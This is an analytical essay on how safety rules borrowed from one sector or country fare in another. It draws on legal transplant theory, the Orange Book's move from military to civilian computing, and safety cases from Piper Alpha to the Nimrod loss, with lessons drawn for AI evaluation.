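# When AI safety rules borrowed from one sector fail in another

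## How rules move between countries and between sectors

Lawmakers have taken much of today's regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) from other fields. A typical case is the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. Before selling such software, a company must show that it meets the legal requirements, a process called conformity assessment, and then put the CE mark on it. Makers of toys and machines have followed this procedure for decades. But a toy that passes a test will pass it again months later, while software may not. Harm from hiring software can also be harder to notice. A child who chokes on a loose part is visibly injured, whereas an applicant whom a program wrongly ranks low may never find out. The procedure could therefore work badly for hiring software even though it works well for toys.

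Comparative lawyers, who study how legal systems differ and influence one another, use the term "legal transplant" for a rule or institution that lawmakers take from one legal system and put into another. The term developed to describe moves between countries, but rules also move between industries. When they do, the field that developed the rule is the source sector, and the one that adopts it is the receiving sector.

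Both main approaches to AI law use borrowed rules. Horizontal regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, applies one set of rules to a technology in every sector that uses it. Sector-specific regulation covers a single field, such as banking or medical devices, and that field's own regulator usually enforces it. A horizontal law applies a borrowed rule to many sectors at once, each with its own inspectors, habits and hazards, while a banking regulator applies it to one sector and can adapt it. Which approach works better depends a good deal on what happens to a rule in its new setting, which lawyers have argued about since the 1970s.

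### Four views of legal borrowing

The modern debate began in 1974, when the legal historian Alan Watson published *Legal Transplants*. He started from the paradox that people describe law as the spirit of a nation, yet borrowing between nations is "overwhelmingly common and important". His cases include rules about goring oxen in the ancient Near East, the reception of Roman law in Scotland, and the English law that settlers took to New Zealand. He thought authority played a large part, since lawyers like to have a respected text to support them and a foreign one will do. In a later chapter, also titled *Legal Transplants*, Watson wrote that borrowed law may not serve a society, or even its rulers, but that it saves the people who write it "from thinking".

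Watson's evidence establishes how often lawmakers borrow rules, but it is much weaker on whether the borrowed rules worked, because a rule can remain in a code for a century without anyone using it.

In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974), the labour lawyer Otto Kahn-Freund asked when a legislature can safely copy a foreign rule. He held that any legal rule may lie somewhere on a scale between a carburettor, which works in another car if it is fitted properly, and a kidney, which a new body may reject. International standards for a shipowner's liability are close to the carburettor end, while rules on collective bargaining between unions and employers are close to the kidney end.

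To judge how readily a rule could move between countries, Kahn-Freund started with Montesquieu, who thought in the eighteenth century that only a great coincidence could make one nation's laws suit another, because nations differed in climate, soil, religion and custom, among other things. Kahn-Freund believed that industrial life had reduced most of these differences, at least among developed countries, where people lived in similar flats and did similar jobs. But he thought political differences had grown, such as those between dictatorships and democracies and between presidential and parliamentary governments. Most important in practice were the organised interests that help make and maintain rules, such as unions, employers' associations and religious bodies. He therefore thought lawmakers should ask "who has planted the roots and who cultivates the garden" more than how deep a rule's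 roots go.

His main example was Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971, which drew heavily on American law. An American collective agreement was generally a formal document for one plant, written in terms a court could interpret. A British one was often a resolution of a standing joint council, made in the course of continuous bargaining, and the Act's new rules treating agreements as contracts suited it badly. In the United States, a regulatory commission decided which union an employer must recognise. The British Act gave a similar decision to a court, although in a parliamentary system a government would normally answer to Parliament for such a policy choice. The Act's scheme for registering unions drew partly on Australia's, under which registration gave a union full access to compulsory arbitration. Britain had no compulsory arbitration, and the scheme did not work.

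The same Act also contained rules against unfair dismissal, adapted from German law. Kahn-Freund thought rules protecting individual workers moved much more easily, but these were still weakened. A German court could order an employer to take a worker back, while a British tribunal could ultimately only award money, because English lawyers held to an old doctrine against enforcing contracts of employment. Parliament repealed the Act later in 1974 but kept the dismissal rules, roughly as his scale would predict.

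Pierre Legrand, in *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997), rejected the scale altogether. He argued that a rule consists of words together with the meaning a particular legal culture gives them, and that this meaning cannot move to another culture. In the article's abstract, he accepted that ideas and forms of words migrate. But what arrives always differs from what left, so in his view no transplant in the strict sense takes place.

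Watson replied in the later chapter that he and Legrand were using one word in two senses. He had never supposed that a borrowed rule would operate exactly as it did in its original system, and he found it hard to imagine that anyone had. He argued that lawmakers borrow rules, institutions, concepts and structures, but not the spirit of the foreign system, and that a shared rule still makes two systems more alike. His example of a borrowed structure was the plan of the *Institutes* of Gaius, a Roman textbook from the second century. Justinian's compilers adopted that plan in the sixth century, and it later reached the civil codes of modern Europe. Watson also complained that Legrand argued from philosophy where the subject needed history.

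Much of the disagreement between Watson and Legrand is about what the word "transplant" means, and Watson has the stronger argument there. But Legrand's point still matters in practice, because two regulators can enforce the same sentence, containing a phrase such as "acceptable risk", and require quite different things.

Gunther Teubner thought the transplant metaphor had misled both camps, since it allows only for acceptance or rejection. In *Legal Irritants* (1998), he proposed that a foreign rule acts as an irritant, setting off changes in the law around it and in the part of society tied to that law, and that those changes alter the rule in turn. His example was the duty of good faith, which a 1993 European directive on consumer contracts had brought into British law. German courts had used good faith to develop detailed duties to cooperate, share information and renegotiate. Those duties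 suited an economy in which firms, banks and employees dealt with one another over long periods and business associations coordinated whole markets. British firms raised money on shorter terms and competed harder, and their associations were weak.

Teubner therefore expected good faith to serve a different purpose in Britain, as a limit on what powerful firms may do to others, so that an attempt to unify European law would create a new difference. He could point to an existing contrast. A British court had treated the whole trade's use of a similar term as a reason against enforcing a seed merchant's limit on liability, whereas German rules treated standard terms the same whether one firm or an entire association had drafted them. His broader claim about good faith was a forecast, made only a few years after the directive took effect.

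### Evidence from 49 countries

All four writers argued from examples they chose themselves. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) provides a statistical test. It classifies 49 countries by where they got their formal legal order, in most cases during the nineteenth century. Ten countries, called origins, developed theirs largely at home: the United Kingdom, the United States, France, Germany, Austria, Switzerland and four Nordic countries. The other 39, called transplants, received theirs from outside.

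Two yes-or-no questions determined whether a country counted as a receptive transplant, and a yes to either was enough. The first was whether the country had adapted the law it received to its own conditions. A country could get a yes without changing much if it had made an informed choice among alternatives. Japan qualified because its drafters followed French law in early drafts, chose German law for the final civil code, and left room for local custom. Colombia copied the Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. It dropped the requirement of state approval for new companies, but the records give no reason for the change. The second question was whether the population already knew the basic principles of the law. Australia, Canada and New Zealand qualified because English settlers had brought English law with them. Eleven countries were receptive transplants, and the other 28 got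 a no to both questions.

The authors wanted to explain what they call legality, meaning how well legal institutions work in practice. They combined five scores from 1980 to 1995 into one index: the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or repudiate contracts. In the sample the index runs from about 8.5 to 21.9. Their main regression gave

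legality = 16.73 − 3.02 (unreceptive transplant) − 2.06 (French legal family) + 4.27 (OECD member)

Each bracket equals 1 for a country in that group and 0 otherwise. The members of the OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, are mostly rich countries. The equation accounts for 74 percent of the variation in the index.

An unreceptive transplant scored about 3 points lower than a comparable origin, or 70 percent of a standard deviation. Receptive transplants did not differ measurably from origins, so the equation has no separate term for them. How a country adopted its law mattered somewhat more than where the law came from. Differences in the written law do not explain the gap. Origins and transplants both averaged 3.00 on an index of shareholder rights, and unreceptive transplants had, if anything, slightly stronger written protection for creditors.

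Imported law works less well where the country neither adapted it nor had people familiar with it, which Berkowitz and colleagues named the transplant effect. They also estimated that the effect lowers income by weakening legal institutions. Colombia's income per head was $1,400 in 1994, and they estimated that it would have been about $3,785 if the country had adapted the same law or had people familiar with it. That figure holds only if every link in the model is causal, which is hard to establish with data from 49 countries.

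The coding is the least certain part of the analysis. It depends on judgments, made more than a century after most of the events, about whether a country's lawmakers had made an informed choice, and it reduces a matter of degree to a 0 or a 1. The paper includes checks on this problem. Counting Mexico, Spain and Portugal as half receptive increased the penalty to 3.47 points. Moving Finland, Norway and the United States from the origins to the receptive transplants left the main result the same, but it could hardly have changed, because the equation already treats those two groups alike. A different set of scores, for 1997 and 1998, gave a penalty of 87 percent of a standard deviation.

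Two difficulties are harder to resolve. Settlers brought familiarity with the law to Australia, Canada and New Zealand, but they also brought capital, schooling and political connections, and a single yes-or-no variable cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of knowing the law. OECD membership also divides the sample in nearly the same place as receptiveness. Only four of the 28 unreceptive transplants were members, compared with 18 of the other 21 countries. The paper suggests that a bad start with foreign law may have kept countries out of the OECD. Poverty may also have kept them out, and the sample has few countries that could help distinguish the two explanations. The direction of the finding is believable, but its size is less reliable.

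Political scientists study this kind of borrowing as policy transfer, and *Learning from abroad* (Dolowitz and Marsh, 2000) describes three ways it fails. A transfer is uninformed if the borrower knows too little about how the policy works in its original setting. It is incomplete if the borrower leaves out something that made the policy succeed, and inappropriate if the borrower pays too little attention to differences between the two settings. The older cases fit these labels well. Colombia's commercial code was an uninformed transfer, borrowing Australia's union registration without its arbitration was an incomplete one, and applying American contract rules to British bargaining was an inappropriate one.

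*The limitations of 'policy transfer' and 'lesson drawing' for public policy research* objects that labels such as "incomplete transfer" restate that a transfer failed without explaining why. The objection is fair, because anyone can call a transfer incomplete once it has failed, but a lawmaker needs to know beforehand which missing part will matter.

### From countries to sectors

Kahn-Freund holds that differences between countries' constitutions, legislatures, courts and legal professions are a large part of what blocks a foreign rule, and Legrand gives these differences even more weight. Two industries in the same country share all of these institutions, so if Kahn-Freund and Legrand are right, a rule should move more easily between sectors than between countries.

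Some evidence from these writers points the other way. Kahn-Freund described how Britain adopted the international rules on bills of lading, the documents that cover goods at sea, but refused those on bills of exchange, which are written orders to pay. Both belong to commercial law, and the same Parliament and courts dealt with both. Britain refused the second set because its lawyers were proud of their own 1882 code on bills of exchange and would not accept that a forged bill could ever bind anyone. Teubner reports a similar split in the work of William Ewald, a comparative lawyer who studied legal change in the American Revolution. Watson's theory that lawyers change the law by borrowing, with little influence from society, roughly fitted private law. In public law, which today includes most AI safety rules, the theory failed because politics drove the changes.

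Teubner also offers a reason why sectors should matter. He argues that law in a modern country is tied separately to many particular fields, some loosely and some tightly, rather than to society as a whole. He thought that Kahn-Freund, writing during the Cold War, had overrated politics, since other rules are tied just as closely to the economy, technology, health or science. Where the tie is tight, a change in the law achieves little unless the field changes too, because the people in it act on reasons of their own, as engineers do on engineering reasons and traders do on prices. If he is right, moving a rule from a hospital to a bank may matter as much as moving it from England to Germany, because the courts stay the same but nearly everything about the field is different.

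When a rule moves to another sector, the supervision, licensing, liability and record-keeping around it can change. Bank supervisors can routinely demand a bank's internal records, while many consumer agencies wait for a complaint. Doctors and pilots need a licence and can lose it, but people who write software generally don't need one. A manufacturer whose product injures a customer may have to pay compensation, so its insurer will look into the risks beforehand, whereas armed forces have wide immunity from such claims. Airlines record what happens on every flight, but an employer seldom learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

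The statistics carry over to AI rules less well than the theory. Berkowitz and colleagues measured whole legal orders generations after they arrived, while an AI rule is a single rule that may be only a few years old, so their coefficients can't be used to estimate how likely a banking rule is to work in a hospital. An analyst can still apply their two coding questions by asking whether the receiving regulator reworked the rule for its own hazard and whether the people it binds already did something similar.

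However, adaptation warrants more suspicion when a rule moves to a new sector than it did in the countries studied. An industry can lobby for changes to a rule until it requires very little, whereas most colonised peoples had no say in the law they received.

### Six questions for a borrowed rule

Lawmakers can use the theory before a rule takes effect, when it can still influence their decisions. The six questions below are a working list drawn from these writers, though none of them presents it in this form.

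1. Is the harm of the same kind? Kahn-Freund noticed that ideas about compensation for accidents spread quickly from country to country, because accidents at work and on the road are much the same everywhere. A rule made for sudden physical injury loses that advantage where the harm is slow, or hidden, or shows up only in statistics.

2. Can those bound by the rule produce the evidence it demands? German judges who had to decide what good faith required could draw on standards that business associations had already negotiated with government. British judges had little of the kind to consult. A safety rule runs into the same trouble if it calls for failure rates that nobody in the new sector collects.

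3. Is there a competent and independent checker? Berkowitz and colleagues give judges, lawyers and other intermediaries a central place, since a rule is worth little unless the people applying it grasp what it is for. They cautiously suggest heavy spending on information and training before a country adopts a foreign law. Training does nothing for independence, which is a separate problem wherever the company under inspection pays the inspector.

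4. Do those bound by the rule have a reason to comply? Australian unions registered because registration got them into arbitration, and British unions stood to gain nothing similar. In other fields the reason may be a licence, a large customer, an insurer or a fine.

5. Does the regulated thing stay the same long enough for someone to check it? The theory gives least help on this point, since its usual subjects, such as contracts, property and marriage, change slowly. The nearest case is again the collective agreement. American law assumed a finished text, and British bargaining rarely produced one. Software that its maker updates every few weeks poses the same difficulty in a sharper form.

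6. Does the rule serve the same legal purpose? Teubner expected good faith to turn from a duty to cooperate into a limit on private power. In China in the early twentieth century, many firms took the name "limited liability company" and remained unincorporated family businesses. A familiar name can outlive the function it once had, so that a certificate which used to assure one buyer that a product met his specification ends up assuring the public that the product is safe.

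## Military computer security standards in civilian business

The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book after the colour of its cover, graded computers by how well they protected secrets. The department first published it in August 1983, with classified military files in mind, and made it a formal defence standard in December 1985. Its developers assumed that commercial customers would want the same protections and that manufacturers would quickly supply them. By 1990 it was clear that those customers had no use for the stricter protections, and in 1999 an international scheme replaced the criteria.

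### How the military came to grade computers

Military agencies ran their early computers in locked vaults, one batch of jobs at a time. Time-sharing, which let many people use one machine at once, ended that arrangement. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly flew unclassified cargo and passengers but occasionally flew secret missions. By 1970 it wanted to plan both kinds of mission on one mainframe that people without security clearances could also use. A Defense Science Board task force reported that year that current technology could not do this safely (Lipner, 2015, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*). Steven Lipner worked on the Air Force's problem in the 1970s, reviewed the Orange Book's criteria before publication, and later ran secure software development at Microsoft.

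The Air Force first paid for its own secure operating system, but the funding collapsed in 1976. Steve Walker, a Defense Department official, then pushed for the department to publish criteria that manufacturers would meet in their ordinary commercial products. Walker considered placing the evaluators in the civilian standards agency now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The department put them in the National Security Agency instead, where their centre opened in 1981. The centre, later renamed the National Computer Security Center, said its main goal was to make trusted computer systems widely available. Manufacturers took part in the early discussions, but the businesses that would use the computers had almost no voice in them.

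The criteria had seven classes. The lowest, D, was for systems that did not qualify for any higher class. The last column below gives Lipner's count of completed evaluations, in which some products appear more than once.

| Class | Main addition to the class below | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can decide who may open their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, a record of each user's actions, no leftover data in reused storage | 32 |
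| B1 | Secrecy labels, with access rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of those rules and a search for hidden channels that could leak data | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | A formal specification of the design, checked mathematically against the model | 4 |

From B1 upwards, the rules came from a model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published in 1973 at MITRE, a research centre that advised the Air Force. Every file has a label, made up of a level, such as Secret, and a set of categories, such as the names of projects. Every user has a matching clearance. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. Writing L(user) and L(file) for the two labels, the main rules are:

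- a user may read a file only if L(user) dominates L(file)
- a user may write to a file only if L(file) dominates L(user)

The first rule stops people reading above their clearance. The second stops them writing below it, and is aimed more at programs than at people. Suppose an officer with a Top Secret clearance opens a document in a word processor where someone has hidden code that copies documents into an unclassified file. The program runs with the officer's clearance, so the first rule lets it read the document, and only the second rule prevents the copy.

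Neither rule concerns whether a file is correct. As written, they would even let a user with no clearance add text to a Top Secret file, as long as the user could not read it.

### What a business wants from its records

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Their main objection to using military standards in business was that the standards focused on secrecy, while companies care most about integrity, meaning that nobody can improperly alter their records, whether by fraud or by mistake. Companies have secrets too, but false records usually harm them more than leaked ones.

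They built their alternative from two old accounting practices. Under the first, the well-formed transaction, staff may change important data only through approved programs that limit how it can be changed. The model is double-entry bookkeeping, where every entry in one account needs a matching entry in another, so an unmatched change puts the books out of balance. The second practice, separation of duties, divides a task among several people so that no one can complete a fraud alone. In a purchase, for example, one employee authorises the order, another records that the goods arrived, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises payment.

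In the military model, a permission relates a person to a file, while in Clark and Wilson's model it relates a person, a program and a set of data. A clerk may be allowed to run one program on the ledger, for example, but not to open the ledger any other way. Someone must certify that each program keeps the data valid, and whoever certifies a program may not run it. The programs also write to a log that users can add to but not delete from.

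Suppose a company keeps its accounts on a machine rated B1. The ledger is labelled Confidential, and a payments clerk holds a Confidential clearance. Because the two levels match, the clerk may both read and change the ledger. When a supplier sends an invoice for $4,000, the clerk changes the entry to $14,000 and arranges with the supplier to split the difference. No information has moved to a lower level, so the clerk has obeyed every military access rule. The machine's audit record shows only that the clerk opened the ledger, which is a daily part of the job.

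Under Clark and Wilson's rules, the clerk could not edit the entry and would have to run the payment program, which the company has certified to release money only when the invoice matches the order and the delivery record. A buyer entered the order at $4,000 and a warehouse worker confirmed the delivery. The clerk cannot do either job, so the program would refuse to pay $14,000. This separation of duties means the fraud needs at least one more insider, but it could still succeed if the buyer joined in.

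The defence establishment took the criticism seriously enough that its National Computer Security Center co-sponsored a meeting in October 1987 to respond to it, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Business also had more than one alternative policy. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, Brewer and Nash formalised a rule for financial firms that bars an analyst who has seen one company's confidential files from seeing a competitor's. Access then depends on what the analyst has already read, which a fixed clearance cannot express. Brewer and Nash called the commercial policies "quite alien" to the military thinking behind the security products then on sale.

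This difference in the kind of harm, the subject of the first of the six questions at the end of the previous section, also shows why a product rating could cover only part of what a business needed. An evaluator can check that a machine enforces permissions, but it depends on each company whether the payment program asks for the right documents and whether the buyer and the clerk are different people.

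### The criteria on the market

Manufacturers' security staff had taken part in discussions of the criteria for years and thought they knew what their products would score. An early draft had named IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to mainframe files, as a candidate for C2, but in 1984 it received the lower C1 rating. People at the time thought this was because RACF didn't clear old data from reused storage. IBM's engineers thought that clearing it would slow the machine too much. A competing product that cleared old data received C2.

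That requirement was plain from the text, but others were not, because the people who wrote the criteria had worked together on Air Force projects and shared a vocabulary that the evaluators and many product engineers did not. For example, the criteria required C2 systems to control access to "named objects", and evaluators and manufacturers disagreed over whether a channel between two running programs counted as one. The draft had included examples of real systems that might have settled some of these disagreements, but the published version left them out. An online forum on the meaning of the criteria collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. One from March 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Legrand's claim that a rule's words move to a new setting without their meaning describes this episode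 quite well.

The disputes cost manufacturers money. By the mid-1980s evaluators were asking for detailed design documents even at C2 and B1, where the criteria required little design documentation. Manufacturers hired people to write these documents, which Lipner says served to satisfy evaluators rather than to guide the engineers building the product. Schneier (2001), in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*, blamed the scheme's commercial failure mainly on expensive testing by a handful of laboratories and on ratings that did not suit civilian buyers.

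Computing also changed faster than the evaluations did. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a retrospective by Schaefer, one of the main contributors to the criteria, notes that the seven classes explicitly addressed standalone machines. Companies soon connected their machines in networks. Later histories record complaints that evaluations took too long to keep up with the product cycle and that customers ran different configurations from the ones rated.

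Demand for systems with the highest ratings was weak from the start. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems were rated B2 or above. Digital Equipment, then a major computer maker, cancelled its high-security evaluation that year for lack of a market. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system but stopped selling it and gave it to a consulting firm. The government had meanwhile lowered its aim with a 1987 policy, known by the slogan "C2 by '92", that required agencies handling national security information to use systems rated at least C2. The policy worked as intended. Evaluators completed 17 evaluations in 1994 alone, compared with 20 in the seven years to 1990.

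Civilian business was an unreceptive setting by the test that Berkowitz and colleagues applied to countries, since nobody had adapted the secrecy rules for it and companies did not already label their files by secrecy level. But that explains only part of the failure, because the rules were already causing difficulty in the military, where buyers did not want many of the high-security systems either. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment, a system based on the Bell–LaPadula model proved almost unusable for military e-mail, in which people constantly combine and forward material of different secrecy levels. Designers could add "trusted" programs that were exempt from the rules, but each exemption weakened the mathematical guarantee. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) lists these exemptions, along with the practical impossibility of removing every hidden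 channel, among the reasons formal analysis of security was harder than it first looked.

### The Common Criteria

The American scheme accepted only American manufacturers, so other countries set up their own, and a company selling on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations. The Common Criteria, signed in 1999, replaced both the Orange Book and its main European rival. Under the new scheme, a manufacturer describes how its product protects data, a laboratory tests the product against that description, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work. More than thirty countries now recognise the resulting certificates.

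The new scheme solved the problem of duplicate evaluations, but evaluations were still slow. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), an analysis by a former evaluator at an American laboratory, reports that they routinely take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. When the manufacturer releases a security patch, a customer must either install it and run an uncertified version or keep the certified version with a known flaw. Certificates can be extended to small updates, but patches come out faster than the authorities can process them.

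Certified products have also been less secure than expected. Researchers defeated one certified device for entering card PINs by cutting a small hole in its case and attaching a paperclip to a wire inside. Lipner writes that when people began searching commercial software for flaws in the late 1990s, evaluated products withstood attack no better than others, although he gives no counts. In 2014 the American authority stopped broad evaluations of operating systems, the Orange Book's central activity, because the security benefit did not justify the cost, but it kept narrower tests of specified features.

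### What survived

The case for the Orange Book rests mostly on its C2 level. Most large manufacturers had their operating systems evaluated at that level, and the features it required, such as individual logins, file permissions and audit records, are now common. These features suited business best, because a company that wants to catch a dishonest clerk needs to know who was using the computer. Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway. He credits the criteria with making manufacturers take security more seriously and with beginning the move toward international evaluation. But he judges that they did more harm than good, because researchers and companies worked for years on secrecy controls and paperwork that few customers valued.

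His verdict on mandatory controls now looks a little harsh. In 2014 he found them in products such as SELinux, an extension of the Linux operating system, but thought their use was confined to specialised national security work. Google has since made SELinux a standard part of Android phones, where it mainly limits what a faulty or hostile program can do rather than keeping Secret files from people without clearance.

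### Lessons for AI evaluation

In 2025 Microsoft commissioned case studies on what AI testing could learn from older fields. Microsoft sells AI and would itself have to pass any strict test that governments adopted. Baker wrote the cybersecurity study in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, and calls security standards backed by testing the closest thing to an answer that anyone has, but "at best a partial success". In Microsoft's summary of the project, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, Baker adds that early design choices carry the "DNA" of their time and are hard to undo. The Orange Book is an example, since a problem with Air Force flight planning in 1970 still determined what a B1 mainframe had to do twenty years later. The summary also describes cybersecurity as an adaptive field, where tests often inform people about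 risk more than they trigger enforcement. That description fits the Common Criteria poorly, because American agencies must still buy certified products for national security systems.

Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from a parallel civilian effort. In the decade after 1965, NIST spent almost four-fifths of its direct computing budget on federal data-processing standards. It produced 27, many of them on matters such as magnetic tape and county codes, and the government has since withdrawn nearly all the standards in the series. NIST's current framework for AI risk is voluntary and sets no firm measures. Choi reads this retreat as strong evidence against uniform mandates for software, and warns legislators against treating compliance with such a framework as proof of reasonable care. The history he recounts weakens the inference somewhat.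 Government auditors reported a dozen times that NIST lacked the money and staff for the job, so the effort may have failed for lack of resources even if the task was feasible.

Patel's objection is more specific to machine learning. Common Criteria evaluators check a list of items one at a time, such as the encryption methods a vendor says its product supports. Evaluators of a trained model have no complete list of its behaviours to check and must discover its characteristic failures. The model also becomes a new version whenever its developer changes the weights, the numbers it learned in training. Patel considers two ways to certify software that changes this often, which regulators of medical software also have to do. Evaluators could certify the process that produces each version and test samples, or they could certify a small stable core and let the rest change. Either approach would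 give buyers less assurance than current certificates offer, and no national authority yet has a workable version of either.

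## Safety cases, from nuclear plants and oil platforms to military aircraft and AI laboratories

The Orange Book listed the features a secure computer needed, and evaluators checked for them. A safety case puts more of the work on the company. The regulator sets a goal, and whoever builds or runs the system must argue, with evidence, that it is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British authorities developed the method for nuclear plants and later applied it to oil platforms, railways and military aircraft. Since 2024, AI companies and government researchers have been trying to apply it to the most capable AI models.

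### How a safety case works

A safety case consists of a claim, the context in which the claim holds, an argument for it, and evidence for each step of the argument. Take an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Suppose its keypad occasionally registers a dose ten times higher than the nurse typed, and the pump has a limiter that should refuse any dose above a safe maximum for adults. A hospital might write the following case, with figures invented here for illustration:

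- Claim: keypad errors will cause a dangerous overdose less than once in fifty years.
- Context: the adult wards of one hospital, where trained nurses enter 200,000 doses a year on pumps that all run the same version of the software.
- Argument: a dangerous overdose requires two failures together, a keypad error and a limiter that misses it.
- Evidence: in tests, the keypad made the error once in 20,000 entries, and the limiter missed one excessive dose in 1,000.

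The expected number of overdoses is then

200,000 × 1/20,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.01 per year

or one in a hundred years, which supports the claim.

A reviewer should look for flaws in this argument. Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. If the keypad and the limiter share a chip, one fault could disable both. If the limiter fails during one in ten keypad errors, the hospital can expect an overdose every year. The context matters just as much. On a children's ward, the adult limit would allow doses that could kill a child. After a software update, the test results would be for a version the hospital no longer uses.

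British regulators usually ask for risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) rather than zero. Risk meets this standard when any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The hospital could not justify leaving out a cheap second chip that would separate the limiter from the keypad, even if the overdose rate already met the claim. Guidance from the Ministry of Defence (2007) accepts historical records, analysis and expert judgment as evidence, as well as test results, so reviewers need enough expertise to tell a sound judgment from a convenient one.

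### Nuclear plants and oil platforms

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A company there needs a site licence to run a reactor, and the licence requires it to write safety cases and keep them current. The regulator's own engineers question the arguments and can withhold permission for the next stage of work.

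The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after an accident killed 167 people on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by the American company Occidental. On 6 July 1988, workers removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fire burst the gas pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to neighbouring platforms.

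Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, reported in 1990. The Department of Energy had inspected the platform shortly before the disaster and found little wrong, and Cullen judged its inspections superficial. He recommended moving offshore safety from the department, which also promoted oil production, to a separate regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, and replacing many detailed rules with goals. Every operator would have to submit a safety case showing that it had identified the major hazards, reduced their risks and provided a refuge where the crew could survive a fire until they escaped. Regulations made in 1992 required these safety cases by law, and an operator could not run a platform unless the regulator had accepted its case.

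Oil platform operators had plenty of information to draw on. A platform stays in one place, and its engineers have drawings of the pipes and valves, so they can calculate where gas would go if a particular joint failed. Oil companies had been pooling records of equipment failures since the early 1980s, and on Cullen's recommendation the regulator began collecting reports of leaks too. Its inspectors knew the industry and could refuse a case, so companies had a strong commercial reason to produce a convincing one.

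No accident on a British platform has since come close to Piper Alpha's death toll. This is weaker evidence for safety cases than it sounds, because disasters of that size were already rare and operators made other changes after 1988, such as fitting more emergency shut-off valves and reforming the permits for maintenance work.

Safety cases worked less well on the railways than offshore, because the document was much the same but the checking was weaker. Cullen also led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London, which killed 31 people. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts the evidence that inquiry heard about rail safety cases. Companies often hired consultants to write them, a practice that one senior railway inspector called "completely ineffective". A former inspector complained that auditors tended to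 "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened in practice. For several years, train operators had submitted their cases to Railtrack, the company that owned the track, rather than to the state regulator.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, was flying over Helmand province in Afghanistan when its crew received a fire warning, within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air. They turned for Kandahar airfield, but they could not reach the fire, and that part of the fuselage had no automatic extinguisher. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board. The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

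The danger had built up over decades. In about 1969 the manufacturer fitted a pipe near the bottom of the fuselage to carry air that could reach 400 degrees. It extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay beside the hot pipe and caught fire. The fleet had a history of fuel leaks, and in 2004 a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod.

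The Nimrod's safety case should have caught this. Regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft, and work on the Nimrod's had begun the year before. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the review, which Pennington quotes in *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave's executive summary calls the result "a lamentable job from start to finish".

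BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot pipe, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the task, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team later dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

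The project team and QinetiQ both reviewed the work and could have noticed the problems. The project team had given the job to a relatively junior person with too little supervision, and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed employee to the crucial meeting and approved the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave later recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. No one at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

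Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on an assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. They were also short of money and attention. A chapter of his review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, describes how the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its output costs by 20 percent in about five years, during a long series of reorganisations.

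The military setting also lacked the outside regulator that Cullen had wanted offshore. The ministry operated the aircraft, commissioned the safety case and signed it off, and its 2007 guidance still described approval by regulators inside the ministry. Kahn-Freund's example of the British unions applies here too. An offshore company with a poor safety case could lose the right to produce oil, whereas the Nimrod team's task was complete once the case was signed, whether or not its argument was sound.

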